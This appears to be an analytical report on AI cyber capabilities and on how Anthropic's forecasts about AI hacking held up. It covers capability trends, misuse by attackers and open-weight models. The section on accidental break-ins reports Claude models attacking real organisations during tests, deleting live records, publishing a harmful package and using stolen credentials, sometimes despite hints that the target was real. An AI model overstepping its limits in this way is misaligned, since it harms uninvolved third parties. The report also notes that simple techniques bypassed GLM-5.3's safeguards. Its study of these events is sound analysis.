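AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using a separate set of narrower tasks that each test a particular skill in a self-contained system. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate (a factor of about 2.8) and about 94 minutes at the faster one (a factor of about 5.9).

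Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and its tasks could not show which because, like Cybench, they had become too easy to measure the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The exact figure is uncertain for other reasons too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The trend is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, which understates what the newer ones can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has data on software engineering more broadly that imply a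 similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The pace of progress on these tasks is fairly well established, at least up to early 2026, but its implications for attacks on whole networks are much less clear. A model that can work on a self-contained problem for twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to take over a company's network, and none of the tasks involved a defender.

### Breaking into real organisations by mistake

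In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three accidental break-ins, which are evidence from real systems rather than simulations. In September, it added a fourth that its July review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

The outcomes varied:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.
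- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model got into that company's database.
- An internal research model examined roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped once it realised that the target was real.

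The January incident happened the same month the Frontier Red Team reported that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded on a minority of simulated networks. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so for about seven months its public account of what Claude could do on a network left out a case where Claude had done some of it on a real network.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had reasonably believed that everything was simulated. By September it thought the models had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to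 do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Those percentages measure willingness, not ability. The incidents show that Claude's skills work on systems that nobody built for a test, which is evidence against the idea that models succeed on ranges only because the designers put a solvable path there. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In at least two incidents, Claude used stolen credentials to get further in, which is one element of a multistage attack.

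But the victims had weak security, and the two that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so these attacks, like those on the ranges, apparently met little or no active defence. Two of the models also didn't set out to attack a particular victim. Mythos 5 didn't know that the security company existed when it published the package, and the research model found one way in after examining thousands of targets. Attacks like these could be useful to a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is, but not to a spy who needs to get into a particular ministry. Opus 4.7 came closest to a targeted attack, since it went after the same company in all four runs.

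The incidents also don't give a success rate, because Claude presumably never tried to attack anything real in most of the runs Anthropic reviewed.

A separate accident happened in Britain in July 2026, when AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic pointed out that the internet access was deliberate in this case. Mythos 5, which had got into a security company's database in another test, was among the models responsible. AISI counted 19 such actions, all of which failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

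## What did Anthropic's leaders predict, and what happened?

Anthropic's leaders have made many predictions about AI and hacking, but few included a deadline. In the table, "early" means the event happened sooner than the speaker predicted.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jason Clinton | AI employees with their own accounts begin working on company networks | April 2026 | The first products for managing such agents arrived | Met, on a loose reading |
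| September 2025 | Jason Clinton | AI keeps improving at the same pace for at least two years | September 2027 | No slowdown in hacking tests so far | Not yet due |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Large cyberattacks have become much likelier this year | End of 2026 | Attackers gave AI more of the work, but nobody has an agreed count of large attacks | Too vague to score |
| April 2026 | Jack Clark | Rivals will soon match Claude Mythos Preview | "Soon" | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in British tests that spring | Met |
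| April 2026 | Anthropic | It "will not be long" before such abilities spread | None | A Chinese open-weight model came close within five months | Right, but too vague to score |
| June 2026 | Jason Clinton | Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by 7 to 10 months | Implies November 2026 to February 2027 for matching Mythos Preview | The same Chinese model came close in late August, on one test | Early |
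| June 2026 | Anthropic's threat analysts | AI will help defenders more than attackers "in the long run" | None | Both sides are still adjusting | Too vague to score |

The vague claims mostly look right so far, but they were easy to get right. "It will not be long" would have been correct whether the wait was a month or a couple of years.

### Why Clinton thought progress was predictable

In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, a conference talk in Las Vegas, Clinton (2025) based his forecasts on the computing power used to train AI models, which he said had grown roughly fourfold a year since the perceptron of 1957. He argued that models get smarter as developers train them with more computing power, so people can expect better models when they see data centres being built. He added that Claude models were helping to train their successors, which would compound the gains.

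Computing power cannot have grown fourfold each year for the whole period. That rate would have multiplied it by 4^68, or about 10^41, from 1957 to 2025. The largest training runs today use around 10^26 or 10^27 operations, so the perceptron would have been trained with a tiny fraction of one operation. Doubling each year fits the full period much better, and fourfold growth fits only the years since about 2010. The error has little effect on Clinton's forecasts, because they extend only two or three years ahead and so depend on the recent rate.

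A more serious problem is that you can't predict from growth in computing power which skills will improve, or when. Claude Sonnet 4.5 jumped ahead at hacking partly because a small team at Anthropic worked on that skill. Growth in computing power is even less useful for predicting how quickly rivals will catch up. If computing power were all that mattered and it grew fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much as the leader would be about 20 months behind (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years). Chinese developers presumably have much less computing power than the leading American ones, but they have been far less than 20 months behind in hacking.

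So the argument supports expecting models to keep improving, but gives little support to any particular date. The British estimates of doubling times suggest that Clinton was right about the continued improvement.

### AI employees

Clinton's best-known forecast was about AI doing office work, rather than carrying out cyberattacks on its own. He told Axios in April 2025 that AI-powered virtual employees would begin to appear on company networks within a year. Each would have its own memories, role, account and password, and much more autonomy than agents had at the time.

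Clinton worried about how companies would manage AI employees, including who would decide what they may access and who would answer for what they do. He gave the example of an AI employee that hacks the system its company uses to test and merge new code, because that helps it finish a task. A human who did this would face punishment, but it is unclear whom to blame when an agent has been running unattended for weeks.

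By September 2025 Clinton had pushed his timetable back a little. In the Las Vegas talk he expected the first start-ups to offer an AI colleague in eight or nine months, around June 2026, and thought the early versions would be rough. It would have a name, an email account and a place in team meetings. He expected the wider effect on the economy in 18 to 36 months, a period that has not started yet.

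In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running what it calls AI coworkers with their own identities and permissions. The launch is enough for the April forecast to come true as stated, since Clinton said only that virtual employees would begin to appear, but it doesn't show that many companies had one.

Clinton's concerns have proved more accurate than his timing. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described criminals who steal companies' AI credentials and use them to run their own attacks, at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. One Russian-speaking group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Claude's accidental break-ins during tests also closely resembled Clinton's example of an agent that hacks something while finishing its task, though the models were competing in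 an exercise rather than working as employees.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's strongest evidence for autonomous attacks came in November 2025 with *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work in the Chinese campaign, which the report described as "a fundamental shift".

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. An agent that sends thousands of commands will do nearly all of the work by volume, even if a person makes every important decision. In this campaign, people had to approve each major step, so it would have stopped without them. The figure is a better estimate of how much labour the attackers saved than of how independent Claude was.

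Some outside experts did not believe Anthropic's account at all. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. The complaint was fair, because without them outsiders had to take the whole account on trust. Anthropic included indicators for several of the groups in its September 2026 report.

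Critics also objected that the attackers had used ordinary tools, and Anthropic's later analysis partly supports this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with hundreds of others that had misused Claude. The group used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than some low-risk ones. They thought it stood out because it had Claude link the stages of an attack together and decide what to do next. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but Anthropic devised the score after the campaign, so it doesn't independently confirm that the campaign was special.

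In his December 2025 testimony to Congress, Graham gave a more measured account than the headline number alone, covering Claude's errors as well as its share of the work. He also presented the campaign alongside three years of test results, which show a trend. The campaign is a single case, so it isn't enough to judge how fast attackers are changing.

### Did attacks get worse in 2026?

Early in 2026, Anthropic warned that large attacks had become much more likely that year. The best data on what attackers were doing at the time come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

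Most of these people were using Claude to prepare. About two-thirds (560 of the 832) used it to help write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which is the core of a multistage attack. Use for this purpose was that low in the year when Claude Sonnet 4.5 first took over some simulated networks without a custom toolkit.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also wrote that the number of attackers using AI was growing, but their figures are shares of a sample, limited to accounts Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so they can't show how many attackers there are. The risk score also doesn't measure success, because it counts potential harm as well as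 actual harm.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more advanced group of cases. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in it, while people set the targets and reviewed what came back. That is much the same division of labour as in the 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic reported that the approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated:

- A Russian espionage group, which had targeted more than 20 organisations, had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rewrite it if so. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the process.
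- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
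- One French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions.

These cases show that attackers could run large operations with generally available Claude models. Anthropic picked the cases for being notable, so comparing them directly with the 832 accounts would not reliably show a trend.

It is harder to say whether this made large attacks "much likelier". ShinyHunters was stealing data on a huge scale before it had AI agents, and Anthropic can't observe what would have happened without the agents. Independent figures would help, but the ones that rose most clearly in 2026 count newly disclosed flaws rather than attacks, and defenders often find those flaws. The warning was probably right that large attacks would become likelier, but nobody can score it properly because Anthropic gave neither a starting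 probability nor a definition of "large".

### How fast did the ability spread?

Anthropic ran the restricted release of Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company expected other developers to build similar models before long, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to the Frontier Red Team post *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

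The head start was short. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws by having it practise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks while it worked on safeguards and gave selected security partners access. This was similar to Project Glasswing on a smaller scale, except that Z.ai then let everyone download the model.

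The Frontier Red Team tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this measure, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. Clinton's estimate two months earlier had implied that this would take at least seven months.

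Fasano and colleagues were more worried about GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic stands to benefit from that comparison, but the concern hardly depends on it, since anyone who has GLM-5.3's weights can remove its safeguards.

Government testers had already measured the gap on GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and of the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's hacking ability was level with Opus 4.6's.

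| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months |

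Clinton's estimate of 7 to 10 months looks too long on three of these measures and fits only the simulated networks. It is close to the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for earlier open-weight models, so he may have been right about the recent past but missed that the gap was closing.

Measuring the gap in months can also overstate how good the open models are. By August, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). The gap widened with more time, as GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

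GLM-5.3 was weaker still on whole networks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the count is generous because a single success is enough for a scenario to be included.

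### Where were the attacks?

In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that there was little public sign of trouble more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of a model similar to Mythos Preview. One might have expected some if Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in April. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked, with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He said those warning about open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail.

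Anthropic's prediction is harder to prove wrong than Lambert suggested. The company wrote in April that the fallout "could be severe", which commits it to very little and has no deadline.

A month is also a short time for attacks to come to light. An attacker has to set up the model, find a suitable flaw and reach a victim, who then has to notice. Even a victim who notices may never learn which model the attacker used. Anthropic can check its records when someone misuses Claude, but Z.ai has no records of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines. The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that there were none. It is somewhat stronger evidence against an immediate catastrophe, which would have been hard to miss.

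Later that month, there was a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument, but he was "nervous about it" and thought "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any. He noted reports that incident responders were under strain and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he cautioned that the industry had a long history of such hacks.

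Lambert also discussed an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. This confirmed from outside Anthropic that the model could do dangerous things. But an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, and Lambert argued that harm requires several such steps to succeed. That seems correct, but it is a better reason to expect the damage to build up gradually than to expect none.

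### Who gains in the end?

Clinton has forecast a lasting advantage for defenders, while the Frontier Red Team thought in August 2025 that defenders would suffer at first. These views can both be right, and Guru and colleagues combined them in June 2026, predicting a difficult transition followed by a world in which AI helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find flaws before releasing new code.

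None of them said how long the transition would last, so no setback for defenders can count against the forecast. Anthropic described one such setback in its September report, arguing that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders because an attacker can now rebuild its tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them, "at least in theory". The 10,000 flaws found by Project Glasswing help defenders only where someone has written a patch and someone else has installed it. Open-weight models complicate the forecast, because defenders can use them too. Fasano and colleagues accepted that defenders can use GLM-5.3, though they criticised its release.

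Guru and colleagues also made their forecast conditional, saying defenders would gain more if industry, government and civil society treated the problem with enough urgency. If defenders end up worse off, one can always say that people were not urgent enough. Lambert, writing at the end of October, did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. He expected that the industry would have to adopt a new way of working with software, at considerable expense.
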